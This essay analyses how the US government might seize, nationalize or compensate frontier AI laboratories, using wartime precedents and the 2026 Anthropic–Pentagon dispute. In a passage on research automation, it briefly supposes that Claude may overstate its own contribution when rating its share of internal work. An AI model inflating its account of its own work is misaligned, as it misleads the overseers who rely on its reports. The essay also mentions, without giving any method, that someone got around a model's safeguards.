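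## How the seizure cases have been used in the argument over AI companies, 2024–2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that forecast a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He expected the Pentagon and Congress to be debating such a project by 2026 or 2027. His model was the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Later writers also cited the seizures of the railroads in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952, and the Defense Production Act.

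### The Manhattan Project and "soft nationalization"

The Army built new plants for the Manhattan Project and hired companies to run them. There was no leading private bomb maker to take over, so the project was not a seizure. Aschenbrenner expected the AI laboratories to join more or less voluntarily, not through a forced takeover, and to end up in a position like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that work closely with the Pentagon.

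That year, other AI governance researchers replied that the government was unlikely to gather the industry into one project. The industry involved more than $1 trillion of private money and tens of thousands of people. Google, Microsoft and Meta had each built their plans around AI, and the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $3 trillion. The researchers expected "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually adds controls while the companies stay in private hands. The government might begin with reporting rules and security requirements, then vet customers, limit research or buy shares. They listed thirteen groups of such measures.

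Cost is a good argument against buying AI companies but a less convincing one against seizing them, because a government can seize a business without buying it. In 1917 the United States took control of nearly all its railroads on a single day and paid the owners a yearly rent.

One critic of the reply thought the legal and financial obstacles would matter little if the government became alarmed enough about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The researchers answered that politics moves slowly and that officials would probably spend two to five years trying milder measures first. The government seized the railroads less than nine months after they formed a voluntary committee, but the country was at war.

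### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Anthropic's contract did not allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon accepted those limits.

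In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not drop its two limits. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic agreed by Friday.

Anthropic said it would support lawful national security work apart from the two prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It also said the limits had "not affected a single government mission to date", as Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*.

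Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His complaint was also practical, because the military cannot fully rely on a product if the supplier can forbid a use during an operation. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the government was acting unlawfully but accepted that this was a real concern.

Anthropic was delivering what it had promised, and the disagreement was over its wish for a say in how its customer used the product. In the best-known wartime seizures, owners and the government had fought over wages, unions, prices or late deliveries.

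Hegseth's threat was also not a threat of seizure, because the Defense Production Act no longer includes a requisition power. The government can prosecute a company that refuses an order under the act, but it cannot take over the company's plant, which it could do under the laws of 1916 and 1940.

### The same model or a different one?

The day after the meeting, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the threat's legal basis depended on whether the Pentagon wanted a product Anthropic already made or a new one, which the act might not let it demand.

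The Pentagon might simply want Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Federal regulations normally let a company refuse a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. The government could also rely on the act's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was certain to win, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

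The Pentagon might instead demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model. Because of its training, Claude may refuse a request even if the contract allows it. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The act defines "services" to include developing critical technology, so the government's best textual argument is that the retraining is a service.

Rozenshtein compared forcing Anthropic to retrain its model to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to grant such a power. The government would have a stronger case against Anthropic, since the Defense Production Act does let it compel companies, whereas the law it used against Apple only fills gaps in court procedure. But forced retraining would also raise a free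 speech question that courts have not settled. If a company's choices in training a model are editorial, the government might be forcing it to express values it rejects.

The wartime cases show why the distinction matters in practice as well as in law. In 1917 the government could order a railroad to carry its freight first, which the railroad already knew how to do. American manufacturers had far more trouble filling orders for unfamiliar British airplanes. Similarly, Anthropic could drop a contract clause just by signing a document, but retraining a model would require its researchers' work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on experience inside a frontier laboratory to argue that such coercion could leave the government controlling a company that had fallen behind.

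Rozenshtein also thought Hegseth might not need to win in court, because a credible threat could be enough to change the company's behavior. In 1917, the government used a similar threat to get aircraft makers to share their patents, without condemning any. That threat was more credible because Congress had explicitly authorized condemnation.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic did not give in, and the administration did not use the Defense Production Act. On February 27 President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supplied Anthropic's computing power. Kat Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the move a "power play aimed at destroying the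 company".

On Tuesday the government had claimed that Claude was important enough to compel Anthropic to supply it, but by Friday it considered Claude too risky to buy, though Hegseth gave the armed forces six months to stop using it. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement.

Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted that the designation would fail in court. They thought Hegseth was relying on a Pentagon purchasing law that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a military system. A contract limit that the Pentagon had read and signed did not seem to pose that risk. The law also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was available, but he could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced a classified contract that it said contained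 similar limits, though the published wording may have left more control with the government. The only earlier publicly reported use of this law or a related one was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

Federal courts reached opposite results on two parallel designations of Anthropic. In August a court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in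 mid-November.

Endrias and Rozenshtein had called the government's strategy "something closer to the beginning of a partial nationalization". That stretches the word, since the government did not acquire or run any part of the company. A closer wartime parallel is President Woodrow Wilson's 1918 threat to bar striking machinists in Bridgeport, Connecticut, from war work for a year. Both presidents used the government's power as a customer to punish people who would not accept its terms. The September ruling makes it easier to punish an AI company this way, but it does not settle whether a president could seize one.

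### Proposals for public ownership

In late 2025 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the public should take over the AI companies, because if AI was as vital to national security as their executives claimed, it was too important to leave to a few billionaires. He expected the AI boom to collapse and the companies to ask for a bailout. The government could then use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices so low that they would be close to confiscation, or put the companies into receivership.

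In his newsletter, Forever Wars, Ackerman acknowledged two obstacles: the Supreme Court had ruled against the seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and the act's requisition power had lapsed in 1953. He suggested that Congress restore that power. He also hoped the Court would abandon the 1952 ruling, if necessary after Congress had added justices.

Ackerman returned to the subject in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it".

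The 1952 ruling is less of an obstacle than Ackerman suggests, because the Court said that Congress could have authorized the seizure. His plan therefore depends more on Congress than on new justices. But restoring the old requisition power would not be enough, because it covered equipment, supplies and real estate rather than whole companies, and it required the government to pay. Taking a company without paying would violate the Fifth Amendment even if Congress authorized it.

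Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a more limited proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They think the two companies may never be profitable, because their models lose value within months and competitors give similar ones away. They propose that the government take over the companies if investors abandon them, and split each in two. A national laboratory would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and those who objected could leave.

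Schneier and Sanders base their case on America's national laboratories and supercomputing centers, not on wartime seizures. Those institutions show that governments can run advanced research, but most of the laboratories and centers began as public projects. Power Jets, a British jet-engine firm, is a closer comparison for converting a private company. It lost its founder and sixteen leading engineers after the government limited it to research. The two American companies might fare better if they kept their products, as Schneier and Sanders intend, but lower pay would give their researchers another reason to leave.

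### The case against government ownership

Adam Thierer opposes outright nationalization and government shareholdings. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and that companies would then work to please officials instead of competing. He also fears for free speech, since a government with power over an AI company could influence its models' output. He would rather deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

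Thierer takes his historical evidence from peacetime regulation. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares until reformers in the 1970s concluded it was protecting airlines from competition. The R Street Institute also points to recent threats by the head of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licenses over their coverage.

The wartime record would have given Thierer better examples. In 1918 the government left AT&T's executives in charge of the telephones and gave the company the higher rates it wanted. President Abraham Lincoln's government denied use of the telegraph to newspapers that printed unauthorized military news. These cases support Thierer's fears about favoritism and speech more than his claim that public control stops innovation. The US Army's wartime telephone network in France used amplifiers that no other network outside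 the United States had, though the Army relied on Bell engineers to build it.

### When might a takeover become necessary?

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, thinks it is implausible that the government would buy the leading AI companies outright. He told Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that the companies are too expensive and that the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. He expects the government to use contracts, export controls and security rules instead.

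Hammond does think this could change if AI replaces so many workers that a handful of companies run most of the economy. In that case, he told Wong and Shroff, "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative." Claw Times reported his comments in its summary of *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, their April 2026 Atlantic article on how far the government might go.

Wartime seizures are a poor precedent for Hammond's scenario. Governments seized businesses to keep them producing through an emergency and usually planned to give them back. Hammond worries about who would receive the income from a permanently changed economy. Returning the companies after two years would not solve that problem. He sees a plausible case for a public fund that owns part of the gains from AI, which would not require the government to manage anything.

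Politicians have proposed or considered government ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a public fund, which would have votes and board seats. The same month Trump expressed interest in government stakes in AI companies, which he called "almost a partnership with the American public". Masnick (2026) cites reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

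The government has also gained influence over AI releases without owning shares. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for companies to give officials access to new models for 30 days before release. Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited.

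The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats these events as early steps in a gradual escalation. Officials first demand information, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring laboratories into classified work. A forced takeover becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. The article names four possible triggers:

- A model becomes extremely capable at something dangerous, such as cyberattacks or biological engineering.
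- Officials learn too late about a major training run or release.
- The military comes to depend on the most advanced models.
- A rival, most likely China, makes a breakthrough.

The railroads fit this pattern fairly well, because Wilson seized them only after voluntary cooperation had broken down. But he took the telephones without any failure of service that clearly required it, and his postmaster general had wanted them for years. A government may therefore skip the earlier steps if someone in office already favors a takeover and gets the legal authority.

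### The cited cases and the record

People in this debate often use "nationalization" for events that differed in who owned the business, who ran it and for how long. The table compares the main American cases they have cited.

| Case | Was it a seizure? | Legal basis | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Yes | 1916 statute | 26 months |
| Manhattan Project | No, the government built new plants | Wartime program funded by Congress | Led to permanent government laboratories |
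| Metal rationing in the Korean War | No, the government allocated supplies | Defense Production Act | Wartime |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Yes | No statute | Less than eight weeks |
| Mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Similar, since a regulator took control and shareholders kept their shares | 2008 statute | No fixed end date |
| Medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic | No, companies received orders | Defense Production Act | During the pandemic |

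In its summary of the Atlantic article, Claw Times says Wilson "nationalized" the railroads. By the broad definition Hanna uses, he did, but the owners kept legal title and got their railroads back. The case shows that Congress can let a president take over a huge industry for a limited time, but it is not an example of the permanent public ownership Ackerman wants.

The uses of the Defense Production Act that Rozenshtein describes, such as metal rationing in the Korean War, are precedents for giving AI companies orders, not for taking them over. The act was already in force when President Harry Truman seized the steel mills, but he did not rely on it.

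## Would a seized AI laboratory keep working?

Seized businesses usually kept producing if the existing managers stayed and the government wanted something they already knew how to provide. British railway managers moved the army to the Channel ports in August 1914, and AT&T's executives kept the telephones working in 1918. When the US government seized businesses with labor stoppages during the Second World War, about three-quarters were working again by the next day and had no further strike under government control.

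Production seems to have depended more on knowing how to do the work than on keeping the same managers. The S. A. Woods plant kept making shells after the Army brought in another machinery company to run it. Victory Aircraft delivered Lancasters under a mining executive, using a design that British factories were already mass-producing. Curtiss's own managers were willing to build Bristol fighters, but the first one they built would not fly.

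An AI laboratory runs finished models for customers, which is a demanding but established service. It also does research to train better models, and nobody has a reliable method for that.

### Managers and researchers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 even under threat. A government that seized the company might therefore face managers like Sewell Avery, whose resistance made Montgomery Ward hard for the Army to run. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and points out that they and the employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. These voting rules would not protect the managers in a seizure, because a seizure order puts a government agency above both shareholders and directors.

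Replacing Amodei could still hurt the business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among its risks. Managers at OpenAI, which announced a classified Pentagon contract soon after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, might be more cooperative. But a government has less reason to seize a company that already does what it wants.

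Keeping the researchers would be harder than removing the managers. To keep workers on the job in wartime, Britain used leaving certificates, and the United States threatened strikers with the loss of their draft deferments. An American coal miner who disliked working for the government in 1943 would also have found most other mines under government control.

AI researchers have better alternatives. California employers cannot use non-compete agreements to stop staff from joining a rival, as jhallard points out, and several rivals would want to hire these researchers. The government would have some leverage over foreign researchers, because it could delay their visas or require security clearances for certain projects. Using that leverage might keep a few people in their jobs, but it could also lead others to move abroad.

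### Data centers that belong to other companies

When the government seized a railroad, it got the track and the trains. The data centers and chips that Anthropic uses, however, belong mostly to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also signed deals in 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX computing power through 2029, which will run on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

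Anthropic has begun a program called Anthropic Direct to depend less on the cloud companies. Even under this program, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for five years.

If the government seized Anthropic and its contracts stayed in force, the government could use the computing capacity Anthropic had reserved, but it would not control the companies that supply it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. The prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they might do so more readily if a seizure had weakened Anthropic.

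The Army had a similar problem with Montgomery Ward, where it had to take extra properties to keep the others running. For AI, a priority order to the cloud companies might be enough to keep a seized laboratory running, if Congress renews the Defense Production Act. Seizing Google DeepMind would raise the same problem, because an order covering only the laboratory would leave the data centers with the rest of Google.

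A government that seized an AI laboratory would need engineers who understood its machines and could maintain the software that assigns work to them. Anthropic, for example, uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has written its own software to decide which jobs run where. The software makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, and Anthropic says it took years of heavy investment to build.

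### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers can switch to OpenAI or Google, whereas a factory owner who disliked federal control of the railroads in 1918 could not switch to a private main line, because the government held nearly all of them. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn and a colleague found that many of these businesses' contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, though Anthropic has been offering discounts for multiyear commitments.

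A government could use Claude for the military without its paying customers, but would find it harder to improve the model without them. Their fees help pay for the computing power that research needs, and jhallard argues that their use of the product also supplies material for training the next model. Users show which answers they prefer and which unusual requests the model handles badly.

### Winning control and losing the lead

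In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that a government could win every legal battle with a laboratory and still not get what it wanted. The writer gives no name but claims to have done a few years of technical work at a frontier laboratory. This is probably John Allard, a software engineer whose personal website uses the same handle and who worked at OpenAI on the service that connects other companies' programs to its models.

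The argument starts from researchers' tacit knowledge, the essay's term for the unwritten judgment they partly rely on to choose experiments and interpret puzzling results. A government can seize data, code and model weights, but it cannot transfer this judgment. Laboratories also overtake one another within weeks. A better coding model speeds up work on its successor, so a small delay can grow into a large one.

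The essay then describes how a dispute might escalate. The government first wins the right to use an existing Claude model on its own terms, but within three months competitors have better models. The government demands Anthropic's newest model and finds that it refuses some military requests because of its training. The government then compels Anthropic to train the refusals out.

The staff do as they are told, but they stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors become nervous, Anthropic struggles to meet its computing commitments, and the government rescues it in exchange for seats on the board. Security clearances divide the remaining staff, and customers gradually leave. By the end, the government controls a company that no longer makes the best models.

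The financial part of this story is out of date. The essay, published in early 2026, described the leading laboratories as far from profitable. By October, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and in the first half of the year had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Its computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, so it could still run into trouble, but a few resignations would not quickly force it to seek a rescue.

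The story also assumes that the government coerces one company while its rivals remain free. President Wilson seized nearly all the railroads at once. If a president did the same to the leading AI laboratories, researchers who quit would have to go abroad, join a smaller company or leave the field. jhallard expects some of them to do that, and thinks the United States could lose its lead over China as a result. But a researcher might find it much harder to move to another country than to another company in San Francisco.

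### How far AI can replace the researchers

jhallard also concedes that the essay's argument may eventually stop applying, because laboratories are trying to automate their own research. In the essay's comparison, a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would break under pressure, while one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work would resemble a defense contractor, which governments have decades of experience managing. A government might therefore get more by waiting than by acting now.

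Anthropic has published several measures of how far this has gone:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude writes | More than 80% (June 2026) | About 90% (October 2026) |
| AI research and development work that Claude leads | Less than 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Success in a test of choosing the next research step | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

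The code figures come from Fortune (2026) and Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Fortune also reports that Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The last row comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and refers to an experiment in which Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects.

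An AI can write most of a laboratory's code without doing most of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to program. The people usually decided what to do, and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Claude also got more done per instruction when the person knew the subject well. A seized laboratory that lost its experts would therefore also get less out of its AI.

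AI has sped up research less than one might expect from the code figures. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Something other than writing code must still be slowing research. Likely causes are deciding which experiments are worth running and waiting for computers to finish them.

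The 26 percent figure is more relevant to a government because it covers research as well as programming. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into categories and had Claude rate how much of each kind of work AI was doing. "Leading" meant that AI did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely alone. Claude may overstate its own contribution, but a rise from under 1 percent in six months is hard to dismiss. If the rise continues, the essay's argument will apply to fewer and fewer people.

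### Who leaves, and what happens next

Figures on departures are much harder to find than figures on code, so most of the evidence concerns individuals. According to Stanford HAI, John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the creation of ChatGPT, helped run an OpenAI research team until 2024 and then moved to Anthropic. He left when nobody was coercing OpenAI's staff, which suggests that people might leave easily if they were coerced.

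Turnover and rapid hiring do not necessarily stop a laboratory from working. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees to 3,000 in the year to mid-2025. Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, reports that after a year there, an engineer was among the longest-serving 30 percent of employees. The engineer had helped build OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, in a seven-week sprint. The company could therefore still produce important products when most of its staff were newcomers. The essay's argument has to depend on a much smaller group whose judgment the newcomers rely on.

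Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, but according to jhallard it had still not caught up with the top American laboratories by early 2026. A government that lost a seized laboratory's best people could expect similar difficulty replacing them, and it would probably offer less money. Meta's experience also means that researchers who scatter to different companies may not help any one rival much. A team that leaves together is a greater threat because it can form a new rival, as a group of senior OpenAI employees did when they left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic.

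### Using a model, stopping work or building the next one

Whether a government needs these people depends on what it wants from the laboratory.

A government that wants to use a current model needs the weights, enough computing power and engineers to keep the service running. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, compared with $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The American railroads seized in 1917 are a fair precedent, since the government wanted priority use of a service that already existed. A priority order might achieve this without a seizure.

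The main drawback is that the model would become outdated, which Schneier and Sanders estimate would happen within months. jhallard accepts that this might not matter for military work where reliability counts most, but it would matter in cyberwarfare, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. A government that wanted the model to behave differently would need the researchers again to retrain it.

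A government needs much less cooperation to stop or secure development than to keep a laboratory working. The Navy's takeover of radio in 1917 is the best precedent for stopping or securing development, because the Navy could shut stations down without the owners' willing help. Rented computing power would even make a shutdown easier, because officials could stop a laboratory's training runs by giving orders to a few cloud companies.

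Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a way to control AI development without seizing companies. Companies would have to accept safety rules and inspections before governments let them acquire large numbers of advanced chips. This is practical because training a leading model requires enormous, visible data centers, and only one to three companies in the world can do many of the steps in chipmaking. Belfield admits that the plan would be less useful if researchers learned to train such models with far less computing power or across many small sites.

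Securing a laboratory is harder than shutting it down, because one employee could copy the weights. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. A seizure would let the government guard the buildings and control access to the files, but it might also make some employees disloyal. The seizure would also have to cover every leading laboratory, just as the Navy had to deal with every transmitter, or the work would continue elsewhere.

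Seizure is least suited to building the next model. That work requires everything a laboratory has, including researchers who want to be there, and Power Jets lost its leading engineers once the government changed their work. Two projects that were not seizures are better precedents. The Manhattan Project hired companies to run new plants, and the Army's telephone network in France relied on willing Bell engineers.

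Belfield suggests something similar for AI, a joint project between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot and grow if the results were good, and companies would join partly to get scarce chips. Belfield thinks building such institutions could take years or decades.

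## Paying for a seized AI laboratory and giving it back

If the US government seized an AI laboratory, it would owe the owners just compensation and would eventually have to return the business. Congress dealt with both problems for the railroads in a 1918 law, which based compensation on past income and required the government to return each railroad in substantially as good repair as when it was taken. Those rules suited an old industry whose assets were mostly steel and land. They would suit an AI laboratory less well, because its investors expect most of its income in the future and its most valuable asset is a set of computer files.

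### What the railroad formula would pay

The standard return was a railroad's average operating income over three years. Imagine a laboratory with these accounts, in billions of dollars:

| | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Year 2 | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The average is (−3 − 8 + 5) ÷ 3 = −2, a loss of $2 billion a year. Under the 1918 law, the average was normally the most the government could pay, so the owners would get nothing for the use of their company, even though it had just earned $5 billion and investors might value it at $600 billion. The government would also keep any profit the laboratory made under its control.

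A government using this formula would save money by seizing a young company early. If the government waited another year and the laboratory earned $10 billion in that time, the average would rise to about $2.3 billion.

The accounts of real laboratories look similar. Anthropic had revenue of only $400 million in 2024 and an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*). It lost another $1.26 billion on operations in the first nine months of 2026, so its average operating result over the three years would be negative. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Yet Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

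The two sides could also disagree about what counts as income. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives four figures for the first half of 2026:

| Measure of Anthropic's income | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion |
| Adjusted profit, leaving out stock-based pay and non-cash donations | $1.6 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion |

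Most of the net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares. The railroads had fewer such arguments because they already reported their income to a federal regulator in a standard form.

The 1918 law let the president pay more when undeveloped or abnormal conditions made the average unfair, and a young laboratory would surely qualify. But the law's only standard for the amount was what he found just, so the government and the laboratory would need another way to set a price.

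### Rent, sale value, or costs plus a fee

American courts base compensation for a temporary taking on market rent. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had run an Omaha laundry from 1942 to 1946, with most of its staff and with one of its owners as manager. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, plus $45,776.03 for unusual damage to the plant and machinery. The owners had wanted the difference between the laundry's sale value before and after the seizure. The Court refused, partly because an owner whose property had kept its value would then get nothing. That could easily happen to the owners of an AI laboratory. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion the following June, according to Fortune (2026).

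The Court also excluded from the price any value that comes from the government's need for the property or the owner's unusual attachment to it. A laboratory could not charge extra because the Pentagon considered its model vital, and its founders could not claim compensation for the loss of their mission.

Nobody rents out whole AI laboratories, so a court would have to guess what a tenant would pay. If the imaginary laboratory expected to earn $10 billion in the coming year, a tenant might pay about that much. But investors who paid $600 billion would expect $33 billion a year at 5.5 percent, the return Congress considered fair for railroads in 1920. The other $23 billion would have to come from growth in the company's value, so a rent of $10 billion is fair to them only if that value keeps growing under government control. In the laundry case the Court allowed payment for lost customers,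 so investors might recover part of any lost growth, but only if they could prove it.

Sale value is the natural measure for a nationalization. For companies whose shares trade, it has the advantage of a public price, but that price can move very quickly. Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offering price on their first day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A government that paid the opening price instead of the offering price would have owed about $500 billion more.

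Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could gain control of Anthropic more cheaply by taking only its two special shares, which together control the company but carry no claim on its profits. Porcaro thinks the price would be more than zero, because control is worth something, but perhaps far below the value of the whole company. A similar approach might work for OpenAI, because a nonprofit with 26 percent of its stock appoints the entire board.

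Porcaro admits that this would be legally novel and that courts might be skeptical. He thinks ordinary shareholders would have a surprisingly weak case for compensation, since Anthropic has warned them that its trust may act against their financial interests. That seems too pessimistic. They accepted the risk that an independent trust would put safety ahead of profit, which is different from the risk that a government would take the trust's place and run the company for the military.

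Under the third measure, the government would reimburse the laboratory's costs and add a fixed fee. Britain paid the jet-engine firm Power Jets this way from 1940. A fixed fee does not grow when the company spends more, but managers who recover every cost still have little reason to economize.

Computing contracts would make this arrangement especially risky for taxpayers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A government that planned to keep control for two years would not want to take on much longer contracts, but Anthropic says short-term computing power currently costs it significantly more. Much of the money would also go straight to suppliers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft.

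The table below compares the measures for a one-year seizure of the imaginary laboratory. In every case the government keeps the revenue and pays the operating costs. The laboratory makes an operating profit of $20 billion in the good year and loses $20 billion in the bad year, when customers leave. The $2 billion fee is also invented.

| Measure | Payment to investors | Taxpayers' result, good year | Taxpayers' result, bad year | Who bears a lasting change in the company's value? |
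|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past income | $0 | +$20 billion | −$20 billion | Investors |
| Costs plus a fixed fee | $2 billion | +$18 billion | −$22 billion | Investors |
| Market rent | $10 billion | +$10 billion | −$30 billion | Mostly investors |
| Sale value | $600 billion | +$20 billion, before the purchase price | −$20 billion, before the purchase price | Taxpayers |

Taxpayers bear the operating risk under all four measures, as Justice Hugo Black thought they should when the government ran the Pewee coal mine. The more important difference, shown in the last column, is who bears a fall in the laboratory's value. If the laboratory fell behind its rivals and was worth only $300 billion at the end of the year, its investors would lose up to $300 billion under the first three measures, while taxpayers would bear that loss under the fourth. Rent is therefore reasonable for a short seizure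 that leaves the business intact, but the fair price gets closer to sale value the longer the government stays.

Under some proposals, the government would pay nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders describes his plan to take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the label makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take anyone's house and call it a tax. It points out that the Supreme Court has required payment even when a city made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box.

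Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the government does not always have to pay for property it takes in an emergency. That exception would probably not cover a long seizure, since the government had to pay for the laundry and the coal mine even though it took them during a world war.

### Why a laboratory is harder to hand back

The railroad companies got back the same track, though they complained that it was worn. A laboratory's owners could get back all their files intact and still suffer a large loss if someone else kept a copy.

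Copying would be especially harmful because AI companies depend heavily on secrecy. Musser explains that model weights probably cannot be copyrighted, since a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. Companies mostly protect their weights and methods as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that an owner loses this kind of property once others can use the secret. This is true even if the information is still useful to the owner, because its value as property comes from the advantage it gives over competitors.

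Officials could examine the weights without destroying the trade secret if they had a duty to keep it. The government would endanger the secret by passing the weights or training methods to another company, much as Britain shared Frank Whittle's jet engine with General Electric. If a competitor received the methods, returning the laboratory would not restore the secret, so a fair settlement would have to include a purchase price for it as well as rent for the business.

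Officials and contractors would remember what they had learned even after the files were deleted. Outsiders can also train a cheaper model to imitate another model's answers (distillation), so broad access to a model can be enough for them to capture some of its value.

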